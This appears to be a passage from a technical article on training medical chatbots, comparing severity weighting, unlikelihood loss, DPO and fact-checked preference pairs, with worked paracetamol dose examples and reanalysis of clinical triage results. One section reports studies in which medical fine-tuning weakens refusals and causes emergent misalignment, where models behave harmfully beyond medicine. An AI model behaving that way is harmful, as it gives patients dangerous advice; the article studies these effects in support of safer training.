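Neither paper names the metric behind its percentages. It is plausibly BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. *Arabic Large Language Models for Medical Text Generation* (2025), which shares an author with both papers, used BERTScore and obtained 65% for AraGPT2-Base. The team also names it in a third paper, *Severity-Aware Curriculum Learning with Multi-Model Response Selection for Medical Text Generation* (Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi, 2026), but there AraGPT2-Base starts at 72.51% instead of 54.04%, so at least the calculation must differ. More importantly, the severity-weighting paper doesn't report separate results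 for critical cases, where the method ought to help. The third paper leaves harmful advice and emergency safety to future work.

### Why a weight cannot tell one wrong answer from another

As the paracetamol example showed, even an accurate severity weight only multiplies the gradient on every answer's score by the same factor. Model C gave probabilities of 0.60 to "15", 0.30 to "10" and 0.10 to the toxic "150". One training step with the largest balanced weight, 1.5, lowers the probability of "150" to 0.06, compared with 0.07 without the weight. But its share of the probability on non-reference answers rises to 31%, compared with 29% without the weight, because the probability of the acceptable "10" falls even faster.

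In image classification, where a model chooses from a short list of diagnoses, researchers can make the penalty depend on the type of mistake. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) multiplies the loss by 20 when the model's top prediction for a cancer is a benign condition, by 5 when it mistakes a benign condition for cancer, and by 1 otherwise. On a set of skin images, one network classified 39% of cancers as benign with ordinary cross-entropy, 26% with weights for rare classes, and 18% with the new penalties. The new penalties gave lower accuracy than focal loss, a common alternative that emphasises hard examples (76.1% against 80.9%), and more false alarms (252 against 176). With the false-alarm multiplier reduced to 1, the network missed under 4% of cancers, but mainly because it classified most images as malignant.

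This method would not transfer easily to a chatbot, because a developer can't fill in a table of penalties for every possible answer. The multiplier also depends only on the model's top guess. For the dangerous Model B, that guess is the correct "15", so the 30% probability of "150" would incur no extra penalty.

### Giving clinical words more weight

A developer can also weight individual words. In *Weighting What Matters*, Weers, Rueckert and Menten (2026) trained a model to write reports on retinal scans. They point out that confusing "image" with "scan" hardly matters, while confusing "multiple drusen" with "no drusen" (drusen are deposits under the retina) changes the finding. They chose 56 keywords, of which 22 are diagnostic, such as "fluid" and "atrophy", and 34 describe amount or extent, such as "no" and "advanced". Each keyword token's loss counts $\gamma$ times as much as any other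 token's, and the total is divided by the sum of the weights. In a report of 60 tokens with six keyword tokens, $\gamma = 6$ raises the keywords' share of the weight from 10% to 40%.

The researchers extracted the stage of macular degeneration and the presence of eight signs of disease from each generated report. They scored both with macro F1, which averages over the categories, falls when findings are missed or false, and equals 1 for a perfect result.

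| Share of training data | Stage, cross-entropy | Stage, weighted | Signs, cross-entropy | Signs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.308 | 0.348 | 0.232 | 0.230 |
| 3% | 0.337 | 0.358 | 0.289 | 0.304 |
| 10% | 0.422 | 0.490 | 0.329 | 0.348 |
| 30% | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.336 | 0.413 |
| 100% | 0.481 | 0.573 | 0.385 | 0.429 |

This is better evidence than the Arabic results because the score concerns clinical findings and the gain appears at nearly every data size. Weers and colleagues conclude that weighting can match ordinary training with up to ten times less data. That holds for staging, where weighted training on 10% of the data beat ordinary training on all of it, but for the signs of disease weighted training needed 30%. The test set had only 86 reports. The weighted method was also tuned more, over twelve combinations of settings compared with four for ordinary training.

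*SURE-Med* (Gu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) weights sentences in chest X-ray reports by how rare the disease is. It scored an F1 of 0.521 on disease labels, against 0.505 for the best earlier system, though it included other changes too. Rarity is easier to measure than severity, but weighting by it can give a harmless rare finding more weight than a common fatal one.

Keyword weights increase the penalty for errors at certain words in a report, but like severity weights, they do not depend on which wrong word the model predicts.

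### Lowering the probability of named tokens

An older loss does penalise particular wrong tokens. Welleck and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each position they named a set $\mathcal{C}$ of unwanted tokens, in their case words that had already appeared, and used the loss

$$-\log p(y_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

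The new term is zero when the unwanted tokens have no probability and grows without limit as one of them approaches certainty. If a developer marks "150" as unwanted in Model C, setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles the downward push on "150" from 0.10 to 0.20, which is still less than the push of 0.27 on "10". With $\alpha = 10$, the push on "150" is 1.10 and the score of "10" rises slightly. One step then cuts the probability of "150", the toxic dose, from 0.10 to below 0.02.

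Lowering one token's probability raises the total probability of the others. The same calculation shows that once an unwanted token's probability exceeds $1/(1+\alpha)$, the loss raises the score of every token that is neither the target nor listed as unwanted. At $\alpha = 10$ this includes "1500", if the developer did not list it. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the token-level method for boosting irrelevant tokens in this way.

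*Don't Say That!* (2019) extends unlikelihood training to dialogue, including inconsistent replies. In medical advice, the unwanted tokens are hard to specify because the same token can be right in one sentence and dangerous in another. If the correct dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, "150" is a tenfold overdose when given as milligrams per kilogram, but it is the correct total in milligrams for a 10-kilogram child.

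### When medical training data make a model less safe

The general models that developers fine-tune have usually already learned to refuse dangerous requests and to add warnings. Fine-tuning on reference answers that lack refusals and warnings can weaken this behaviour. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,100 high-risk medical requests and used an LLM judge to mark the answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, answered unsafely 1.6% of the time. The rates for three medical models in the same family were 4.8%, 23.9% and, for UltraMedical, 61.2%.

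Medical fine-tuning can make a model much less safe, but it doesn't always. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cross-entropy, because UltraMedical's developers also trained it on preferences. The results also depend on the test. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while three other medical model families were less safe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues argue in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that a reliable safety estimate requires repeating both the fine-tuning and the evaluation.

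Fine-tuning on incorrect reference answers can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves harmfully on questions unrelated to the field of those answers. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health and law, with correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any one field caused emergent misalignment. Subtly incorrect answers, which reviewers are more likely to miss, caused slightly more of it than obviously incorrect ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) points out that benign versions of the same datasets don't have a comparable effect, so fine-tuning itself is not the cause.

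Developers may be able to limit the spread of misalignment beyond medicine. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. Bad medical advice was an exception, because the harmful behaviour appeared early and the researchers could not separate it from learning the task. Diluting the bad advice looks more promising. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed bad medical advice half and half with ordinary conversations, and the two models they trained showed negligible misalignment outside medicine. A real medical dataset with some bad answers among many good ones is probably closer to this mixture than to a dataset of only bad advice, though the bad answers would still teach the chatbot bad medicine.

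### Selecting safer examples

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, looked for unsafe answers in HealthCareMagic-100k, a widely used collection of online consultations. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated only 28% of the doctors' replies as safe. One of the replies with the worst rating was to a patient with a swollen neck after a root canal, who had asked whether to fly and go diving. The doctor saw no need to postpone the trip and prescribed an antibiotic and painkillers. However, the rating criteria were meant for chatbots, and under them any personal prescription counts as unlicensed practice. Some replies may therefore have been rated low for advice that is proper from a doctor but not from a chatbot.

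GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote 45,000 replies to be more cautious. Five clinicians reviewed 25,000 of these in three rounds and corrected those that failed. The candidate pool combined the other 20,000, which were not reviewed, with 5,000 of the worst-rated original replies. The selection method had to pick 20,000 of these 25,000 candidates, using the reviewed answers as a guide and without access to the ratings.

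The method, S-BDS, gives each candidate a weight, starting from an average of 1, and solves two problems at once (hence "bilevel"). The inner problem is to fine-tune a model on the weighted candidates. The outer problem is to choose weights such that the resulting model has a low cross-entropy on the reviewed answers. Solving the inner problem afresh for every choice of weights would take far too long, so the program alternates between two small updates:

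1. It moves the model mostly towards a reviewed answer and slightly towards a candidate, in proportion to the candidate's weight.
2. It lowers the candidate's weight by an amount that depends on the model's loss on it.

Over time, candidates lose weight relative to the rest if a model trained on reviewed answers assigns them low probability. A third term rewards spreading the weight across many candidates. In an earlier method, SEAL, 5% of the examples in one dataset held 42% of the weight, which made the ranking of the others unreliable. With the extra term, 5% of the examples held 13%. Finally, the program keeps the top 80% of the candidates and fine-tunes the original model on them with plain cross-entropy.

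In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues combined the reviewed and selected answers into a safety set and mixed it with 50,000 unchanged consultations. They measured safety as the share of 466 patient questions that a model answered safely, as judged by GPT-4. They measured medical quality with HealthBench, a test that uses doctors' scoring criteria.

| Training data | Llama safe answers | Llama quality | Qwen safe answers | Qwen quality |
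|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 candidates | 57.3% | 15.1% | 79.8% | 30.8% |
| Random 20,000 | 62.9% | 14.6% | 81.8% | 31.2% |
| 20,000 chosen by SEAL | 64.7% | 18.9% | 82.6% | 31.3% |
| 20,000 chosen by S-BDS | 69.3% | 19.0% | 85.6% | 31.8% |
| Untouched consultations only | 38.0% | 19.9% | 69.7% | 33.5% |
| Half untouched, half safety set | 55.6% | 21.3% | 78.5% | 34.2% |
| Safety set only | 74.7% | 19.8% | 86.3% | 33.0% |

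The advantage of S-BDS over SEAL is uncertain. A random subset contains about the same proportion of bad replies as the whole pool, yet on Llama it led to 5.6 points more safe answers than the whole pool did. That gap is larger than the 4.6 points between S-BDS and SEAL, and Shi and colleagues used a single random seed.

The safety set had a much clearer effect. Replacing the untouched consultations with it nearly doubled Llama's share of safe answers and barely changed medical quality. The gain is partly due to overlap between training and testing, since the rewriting followed the same five risk categories as the safety benchmark. Clinicians who did not know which model had written an answer agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of 480 answers, so the improvement is probably not just a quirk of GPT-4's judging. But the results don't include either model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning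 preserved the models' original safety. They also don't include a model trained on the reviewed answers alone, which would show what the selected ones added.

A full run of S-BDS took about eight hours on one graphics card. The clinicians had to read 25,000 answers three times.

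## Clinical tasks trained on good answers and then on pairs of good and bad answers

Shi and colleagues looked for unsafe replies to keep them out of the training data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead uses such replies in training, as the rejected answers in preference pairs. Savage and colleagues compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO on several clinical tasks. Most scores improved with DPO, but the study doesn't establish that the bad answers caused the improvement, and one score improved even though the model missed more urgent messages.

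### How DPO turns comparisons into a loss

DPO rests on the same two assumptions as reinforcement learning from human feedback. One is the Bradley-Terry model, the formula given earlier in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The other is that the policy $\pi$ should earn a high reward without drifting far from the starting model $\pi_0$, with $\beta$ setting the penalty for drift. The best policy for that objective is

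$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without it. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

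The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference. Write $y^+$ for the preferred answer, $y^-$ for the rejected one, and $\Delta$ for the change in the log probability of $y^+$ since the start of training minus the change for $y^-$:

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}$$

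The loss for the pair is the negative log probability of the preference that the rater expressed:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The reward model has dropped out. A developer needs only the pairs, the model in training and a frozen copy of the starting model.

Suppose training starts from Model C in the paracetamol example, which gave "15" a probability of 0.60, "10" a probability of 0.30 and the toxic "150" a probability of 0.10. If the pair prefers "15" to "150" and training can change each score directly, the gradient raises the score of "15" and lowers the score of "150" by equal amounts, leaving the score of "10" unchanged. When both scores have moved by 3.5, the probabilities are 0.985 for "15", 0.015 for "10" and 0.00015 for "150". The acceptable alternative, "10", was three times as likely as the toxic dose and is now about a hundred times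 as likely. Severity weights cannot produce such a shift, but DPO would not change the ratio between "10" and a dose that appears in no pair, such as "1500".

Before training, $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If $\beta = 0.3$ and the log probability of the preferred answer rises by 2 while that of the rejected answer falls by 5, then $\Delta = 7$ and the loss is $-\log \sigma(2.1)$, or 0.116. These changes are measured in nats, so a rise of 2 multiplies a probability by 7.4 and a fall of 5 divides it by 148.

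The gradient from each pair is scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. With $\beta = 0.3$, the sigmoid factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.11 at $\Delta = 7$, so a pair has less influence once the model has separated its two answers. A larger $\beta$ makes this factor fall at a smaller gap. The loss reaches 0.115 at a gap of 21 nats with $\beta = 0.1$ but at only 4.2 with $\beta = 0.5$, which is why a larger $\beta$ tends to keep the model closer to where it started.

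However, that restraint depends partly on disagreement among raters. If 80% of them preferred the first answer, the average loss at $\beta = 0.3$ would be lowest at a gap of 4.6 nats. If the data come from an answer key that always marks the same answer as better, a wider gap always gives a lower loss, so the drift is limited by when the developer stops training.

### The loss can fall while the good answer becomes less likely

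The loss at $\beta = 0.3$ is also 0.115 if the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 3 nats and that of the rejected answer falls by 10. The preferred answer then becomes about 20 times less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can lower the loss through the rejected answer alone, regardless of the preferred answer's probability. The probability removed from both answers goes to answers outside the pair, which have no ratings in the data.

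Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely, because the scores of both depend on shared weights. If training could change each score directly, the preferred answer would always gain probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small and mid-sized models on a single prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

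Their explanation concerns the model's last step, where it scores each token by multiplying a vector for the text so far with a vector for that token. Training on the pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words share, presumably including their negative meaning, and the remaining direction may raise the score of "Yes". With longer answers, too, the preferred answer tends to lose more probability when the model's internal representations of the two answers are more similar.

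Preference training can weaken the safety behaviour it is meant to teach. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a cross-entropy term for the preferred answer. Medical pairs may be vulnerable, since a correct dose and a tenfold overdose can differ by one character. But removing all such pairs would also remove some of the distinctions that a medical chatbot most needs to learn.

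Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the effect in a 410-million-parameter model they had trained on general conversations. On average, the log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.9 nats and that of rejected answers by 26.35, while that of the model's most probable outputs rose by 5.85. Their remedy reduces how strongly training lowers a rejected answer's probability once it is very low. With it, preferred answers gained about 1.2 nats, and the gap between preferred and rejected answers still grew by 8.5. The model was very small, and they trained it for five or six passes through the data.

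The same pattern occurs in clinical training. Savage and colleagues published many of their models on the website Hugging Face, along with training logs. *MedQA_L3_1000steps_1e6rate_03beta_CSFTDPO* covers a run on medical exam questions with $\beta = 0.3$, and *MedQA_L3_1000steps_1e6rate_05beat_CSFTDPO* covers one with $\beta = 0.5$. Dividing the logged rewards by $\beta$ gives the change in log probability. The figures below are averages over held-out questions.

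| Run and stage | Loss | Right answer, change in nats | Wrong answer, change in nats | Pairs in which the right answer gained on the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.3$, 50 steps | 0.63 | −2.6 | −3.1 | 74% |
| $\beta = 0.3$, 100 steps | 0.61 | +12.7 | +8.3 | 69% |
| $\beta = 0.3$, 1,000 steps | 0.43 | +9.6 | +0.1 | 83% |
| $\beta = 0.5$, 1,000 steps | 0.57 | −3.6 | −11.4 | 81% |

Between steps 50 and 100 of the first run, the loss barely moved, yet the right answer went from 14 times less likely than at the start to about 300,000 times more likely. At the end, the two runs had separated almost the same share of pairs, one mainly by raising the right answer and the other by lowering the wrong one. A developer who watched only the loss or the share of separated pairs could not have told which kind of run it was. The difference may not be due to $\beta$, because according to the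 logs the second run started from the original Llama and the first from a model after SFT. I also can't tell whether either run produced a model that the article reports on.

Training can also fail outright. In Hugging Face's *MedQA_L3_1000steps_1e5rate_01beta_CSFTDPO*, with a learning rate ten times higher, the right answer became about 120 million times less likely and the wrong one about 36 million times less likely. The loss ended at 0.98, above where it began. Here the loss did reveal the problem. (Longer DPO training also led to a collapse in a model for planning infertility treatment.)

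### Four clinical tasks

Savage and colleagues used two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct from Meta and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They fine-tuned each with SFT, kept the version that did best on a development set, and applied DPO to it with the same prompts and preferred answers. Each training set had at most 4,500 examples, a size the researchers consider realistic for a single hospital.

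| Task | Training / test examples | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a urinary tract infection from white cells in the urine without symptoms | 300 / 200 | Physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis |
| Sort patient messages by urgency and by who should reply | 1,300 / 200 | One physician's label | The other label |
| Answer medical exam questions without seeing the options | 4,095 / 410 | Answer key | Random incorrect option |
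| Summarise a hospital discharge note in 2–3 sentences | 4,500 / 300 | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary |

In Rafailov and colleagues' standard procedure, the model that is about to undergo DPO writes both answers and people choose between them, so the rejected answers are mistakes that the model makes. Savage and colleagues instead took their pairs from labels, answer keys and an older model. This is cheaper, but much of the training may go towards correcting errors that the model was unlikely to make. Other teams have made pairs automatically by checking facts.

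Physicians graded the exam answers, and GPT-4 graded the summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. The remaining scores are F1, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that were correct.

| Task | Llama, original | Llama, SFT | Llama, DPO | Mistral, original | Mistral, SFT | Mistral, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
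| Summaries | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Who should reply | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Urgency | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Urinary infection | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The gains from DPO over SFT were statistically significant for both models on the exam questions, the summaries and the choice of who should reply, but only for Llama on urgency.

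The exam result is the strongest evidence for DPO. Two physicians graded each answer and agreed 97.2% of the time, and a third settled the rest. An answer counted as correct if it was equivalent to the key or equally good, so the models could not score just by copying the key's wording. DPO added 8 points for Llama and 7 for Mistral, or about 30 questions each, but Llama still got 64% of the questions wrong. In the training log with $\beta = 0.3$, the right answer had become more likely relative to the wrong one in 83% of held-out pairs. A model can therefore do well on pairs and still often fail to produce the right answer itself, because each pair covers only one wrong answer and a model that writes freely can give many others.

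For the urinary infections, SFT alone brought both models to an F1 of at least 0.97, which left almost nothing for DPO to improve. DPO still made the right label much more likely relative to the wrong one, widening the gap from 9.4 nats to 23.6 in Hugging Face's *UTI2_L3_1000steps_1e7rate_01beta_CSFTDPO*. A wider gap has no practical benefit when the model already chooses the right label.

The grades for the summaries are less reliable because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results. A model could therefore score higher by writing more like GPT-4, even if doctors didn't find its summaries more useful. DPO adds to this problem because it trains on pairs that contrast GPT-4's style with Llama 2's. The gains were 0.13 and 0.10 points on the five-point scale. Physicians who did not know which model wrote each summary could check for missing diagnoses and invented details.

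DPO also took longer to train than SFT. On one graphics card, 1,000 training steps for the infection task took 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO. For the summaries, they took 50 and 160 minutes. The abstract gives a ratio of 2–3 and the main text gives 2–4. DPO is slower partly because it processes two answers for each prompt. Since it came after SFT here, the whole procedure took roughly three to five times as long as SFT alone.

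### Better triage scores and missed urgent messages

The article gives two values for Mistral's score after SFT on the question of who should reply, 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results. In the preprint, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), Mistral sent 25% of the messages that needed a physician to a physician after SFT, up from 20%, and its handling of the other messages improved by one point. These small gains fit 0.52 better than 0.58. The 0.58 may be a copying error, since it is also Llama's score. DPO's advantage over SFT is large with either value.

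After SFT, Llama recognised 34% of the messages that needed a physician, and after DPO it recognised 80%. For Mistral, the share rose from 25% to 64%. But after DPO, both models also wrongly sent more of the messages meant for a medical assistant to a physician. That share rose from 1% to 16% for Llama and from 5% to 11% for Mistral.

In the same preprint, Llama's F1 for urgency rose from 0.79 after SFT to 0.91 after DPO, but the share of urgent messages that it recognised fell from 76% to 63%, having been 89% before any fine-tuning. The reported F1 cannot refer to urgent messages, because a model that finds 63% of them cannot score above 0.77, even with no false alarms. All six reported scores match, to two decimals, an F1 for the non-urgent messages in a test set where about 17% of the messages were urgent. On that assumption, each model would make the following errors in 1,000 messages,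 170 of them urgent.

| Model | Urgent messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 19 | 249 |
| Llama, SFT | 41 | 257 |
| Llama, DPO | 63 | 83 |
| Mistral, original | 63 | 125 |
| Mistral, SFT | 61 | 141 |
| Mistral, DPO | 41 | 183 |

Whether DPO helped depends on how much worse it is to miss an urgent message than to raise a false alarm. If a missed message is more than about four times as bad, the original Llama is better than the version after DPO, although its F1 is 0.10 lower. For Mistral, whose score fell slightly, DPO improves on SFT if a missed message is more than about twice as bad. A clinic would probably consider it well over four times as bad, since a false alarm takes a few minutes of attention and a missed message may delay urgent care.

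The DPO loss does not discourage this outcome. It gives equal weight to pairs made from urgent and routine messages, and most messages are routine. The percentages are also uncertain, because only a minority of the 200 test messages can have been urgent. One physician labelled every message, and the team left out ambiguous ones, which a working triage system would have to handle.

### Does DPO give deeper comprehension?

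Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word association, while training on both positive and negative examples "enables deeper comprehension". They offer this hypothesis to explain why SFT was enough for infections but not for triage, exam questions or summaries. The infection result is weak support for the hypothesis, since no method could have improved on SFT by more than 2 or 3 points.

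The triage result doesn't fit the explanation well either. If a message is either urgent or routine, the label "urgent" already implies that "routine" is wrong, so the rejected label adds no information. Let $s$ be the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, and $s_0$ its value after SFT. Once a model gives nearly all its probability to the two labels, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(s), \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta(s - s_0)\bigr)$$

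SFT and DPO both push $s$ upwards on every example and differ only in how hard they push. The strength of the cross-entropy push in SFT equals the probability of the wrong label, so a message that the model gets right with 99% confidence has almost no influence. DPO starts by pushing equally hard on every message, including those the model already sorts correctly, so at first it, if anything, concentrates training on the model's mistakes less than SFT does.

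DPO may have helped triage simply because it concentrates training on the label. SFT averages the loss over all the words of an answer, so when the label is part of a sentence, most of the loss comes from the other words. In DPO, the words that both answers share before the label cancel out. Weers and colleagues obtained better retinal reports by giving diagnostic keywords more weight, without using any rejected answers.

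The explanation is more plausible for exam questions, where a wrong option adds information by ruling out one tempting diagnosis among many. But the preprint includes a fifth task on which deeper comprehension should have raised scores. The models had to find the cause of a low sodium level from three laboratory values, in 1,200 cases that were otherwise worded identically. Both models started with an F1 of 0.18. After SFT they scored 0.18 and 0.16, and after DPO 0.27 and 0.16, with no significant gain. If these scores are averages over the three equally common diagnoses, a model that always gave the same diagnosis would score 0.17.

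The journal article leaves out this task, the only one built around numbers. The omission matters for a chatbot that gives doses or interprets test results. Someone who read only the article would see fine-tuning succeed in almost every case.

A further problem with all the comparisons is that the DPO models had more training. DPO always came after SFT, on the same questions, so its gains could be due to the new objective, the rejected answers or simply a second round of training. In *MedQA_L3_1000steps_1e6rate_SFT*, the SFT log for the exam questions, tsavage68 reports about one pass through the data and a validation loss that levels off at 0.367. More SFT might still have helped, because the learning rate in that run shrinks towards zero by the end, which would flatten the curve anyway, whereas DPO began with a fresh schedule. DPO also had more chances to find a good setting, since the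 team tried three values of $\beta$ as well as four learning rates.

The comparison lacks a control in which the same SFT model gets a second round of SFT, with the same questions, number of steps and number of trial settings as DPO, and a fresh learning-rate schedule. If this model also reached about 36% on the exam questions, the extra training would explain the gain. If it stayed near 28%, the gain would be due to the DPO objective or the rejected answers. A further DPO run could separate these two causes by taking each rejected answer from an unrelated question. The loss would be the same, but the rejected answer would no longer rule out a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

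## Fact-checked answer pairs in medicine, radiology and law

Savage and colleagues used ready-made rejected answers. A program can instead build preference pairs from answers a model has written, by checking which of two answers contains fewer false statements. This needs no human graders, and researchers have used it or similar methods for medical questions, X-ray reports and legal advice. Which answers the training rewards depends on how the program counts false statements and what it checks them against.

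### Splitting an answer into claims

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, set out the procedure that most later work follows:

1. A model writes several answers to each question (six in their medical experiment).
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims, each of which states a single fact.
3. A program scores every claim and averages the scores over the answer.
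4. Any two answers to the same question form a pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. The program discards ties.

Six answers make 15 pairs, so 900 training questions about 150 medical conditions gave up to 13,500 pairs for DPO.

Tian and colleagues tried two ways of scoring the claims in an answer. In one, a small fact-checking model classifies each claim as supported or unsupported by the relevant Wikipedia article, and the answer's score is the share of supported claims. In the other, which uses no source, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question and a language model answers it 20 times. The program groups matching answers, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and if 18 of the 20 answers are "cello", the claim scores 0.9.

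The largest group doesn't have to agree with the claim. If the original answer had called him a flutist, the question and the score of 0.9 would have been the same. The method therefore favours answers on subjects where the model is confident. This helps to the extent that models are right when they are confident, but an error that the model makes every time gets a perfect score.

Checking against a source can also fail. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) tested a detector of false medical claims on synthetic descriptions of disorders and obtained an AUC of 0.76. Given one true and one false claim, a detector with that score rates the true one as more likely to be false about a quarter of the time.

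### Fewer false claims in medical answers

Tian and colleagues tested the models on 50 other medical conditions and on biographies of 59 people. The table gives the average number of true and false claims per answer for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own chatbot, trained in the usual way on human preferences.

| Version | Medical, true | Medical, false | Medical, share true | Biographies, true | Biographies, false | Biographies, share true |
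|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6% | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% |
| DPO, pairs scored with Wikipedia | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| DPO, pairs scored by confidence | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

On medical questions, training on Wikipedia-scored pairs led to an error rate about 40% lower than SFT or ordinary preference training did. The gain was smaller for the older Llama-1, where the share of true claims rose from 63.0% to 70.7%. Confidence scoring raised that share only to 64.2%, and the number of false claims per answer increased because the answers became longer.

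A developer today would usually start from a finished chatbot. When Tian and colleagues applied the Wikipedia method to one, Llama-2-Chat, the share of medical claims that were true rose from 63.6% to 68.2%. But on average there was only one fewer false claim for every four answers, and also one fewer true claim.

The same kind of checker both ranked the training pairs and graded the results, so the models might have learned to score well with it without becoming more accurate. To test this, Tian and colleagues paid people to check answers from Llama-1, and these raters also found an improvement on medical questions, from 66% of claims correct to 84%. However, the raters used the same Wikipedia articles as the checker, so their results suggest that it interpreted the articles correctly but don't show whether the articles were medically accurate.

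*FLAME* (2024) reproduced the gain on biographies, but found that the effect of DPO depends on where the preferred answers come from. DPO made the trained model hallucinate more than SFT did when the preferred answers came from a model that could look facts up and the rejected ones came from the same model without that help. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on unfamiliar facts encourages hallucination.

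Developers who already have human preference pairs can also correct them. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) notes that annotators often choose fluent or confident answers that are wrong. It swaps the labels of pairs where annotators preferred the hallucinated answer, and changes the DPO loss to emphasise pairs whose answers differ in correctness.

### Penalising only the false sentences

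Ordinary DPO raises the probability of the whole preferred answer, including any false sentences, and lowers that of the whole rejected answer, including any true ones. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the preferred answer's false sentences and the rejected answer's true sentences out of the loss. If the preferred answer has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the rejected answer has five of each, training raises the probability of only the eight true sentences in the preferred answer and lowers that of only the five false ones in the rejected answer.

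They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions, using a model called ANAH-v2 to mark each sentence. ANAH-v2 marked 49.2% of the original model's sentences as correct, compared with 68.4% after ordinary DPO and 77.5% with the mask. The same three models scored 19.4%, 23.4% and 25.6% on FactScore, the Wikipedia checker that Tian and colleagues had used. The mask therefore beat ordinary DPO by about 9 points on ANAH-v2 and 2 on FactScore. The final model's two scores differ by about 50 points, partly because ANAH-v2 counts sentences and FactScore counts single facts. A developer could hardly use either score to tell users how often the chatbot is right.

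Gu and colleagues also let the model consult a reference document when writing the preferred answers, much as in *FLAME*. The share of correct sentences fell to 39.4%, below its starting level, because the model wrote nearly twice as many correct sentences as before but nearly three times as many false ones.

### Why scoring by share rewards saying less

The parent who asked about paracetamol could receive two different answers. The longer one makes ten claims. Eight are true, including the dose per kilogram, the interval between doses, the daily maximum and the signs that call for a doctor. The other two, about the drug's history, are false. The shorter answer makes four claims, all true: paracetamol lowers fever, relieves pain, comes as a liquid and comes as tablets.

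| | Ten-claim answer | Four-claim answer |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 8 | 4 |
| False claims | 2 | 0 |
| Share true | 80% | 100% |
| True minus false | 6 | 4 |

Scoring by the share of true claims gives a higher score to the answer that doesn't help the parent. The longer answer would still score 80% even if its two false claims were a tenfold dose and an hourly interval.

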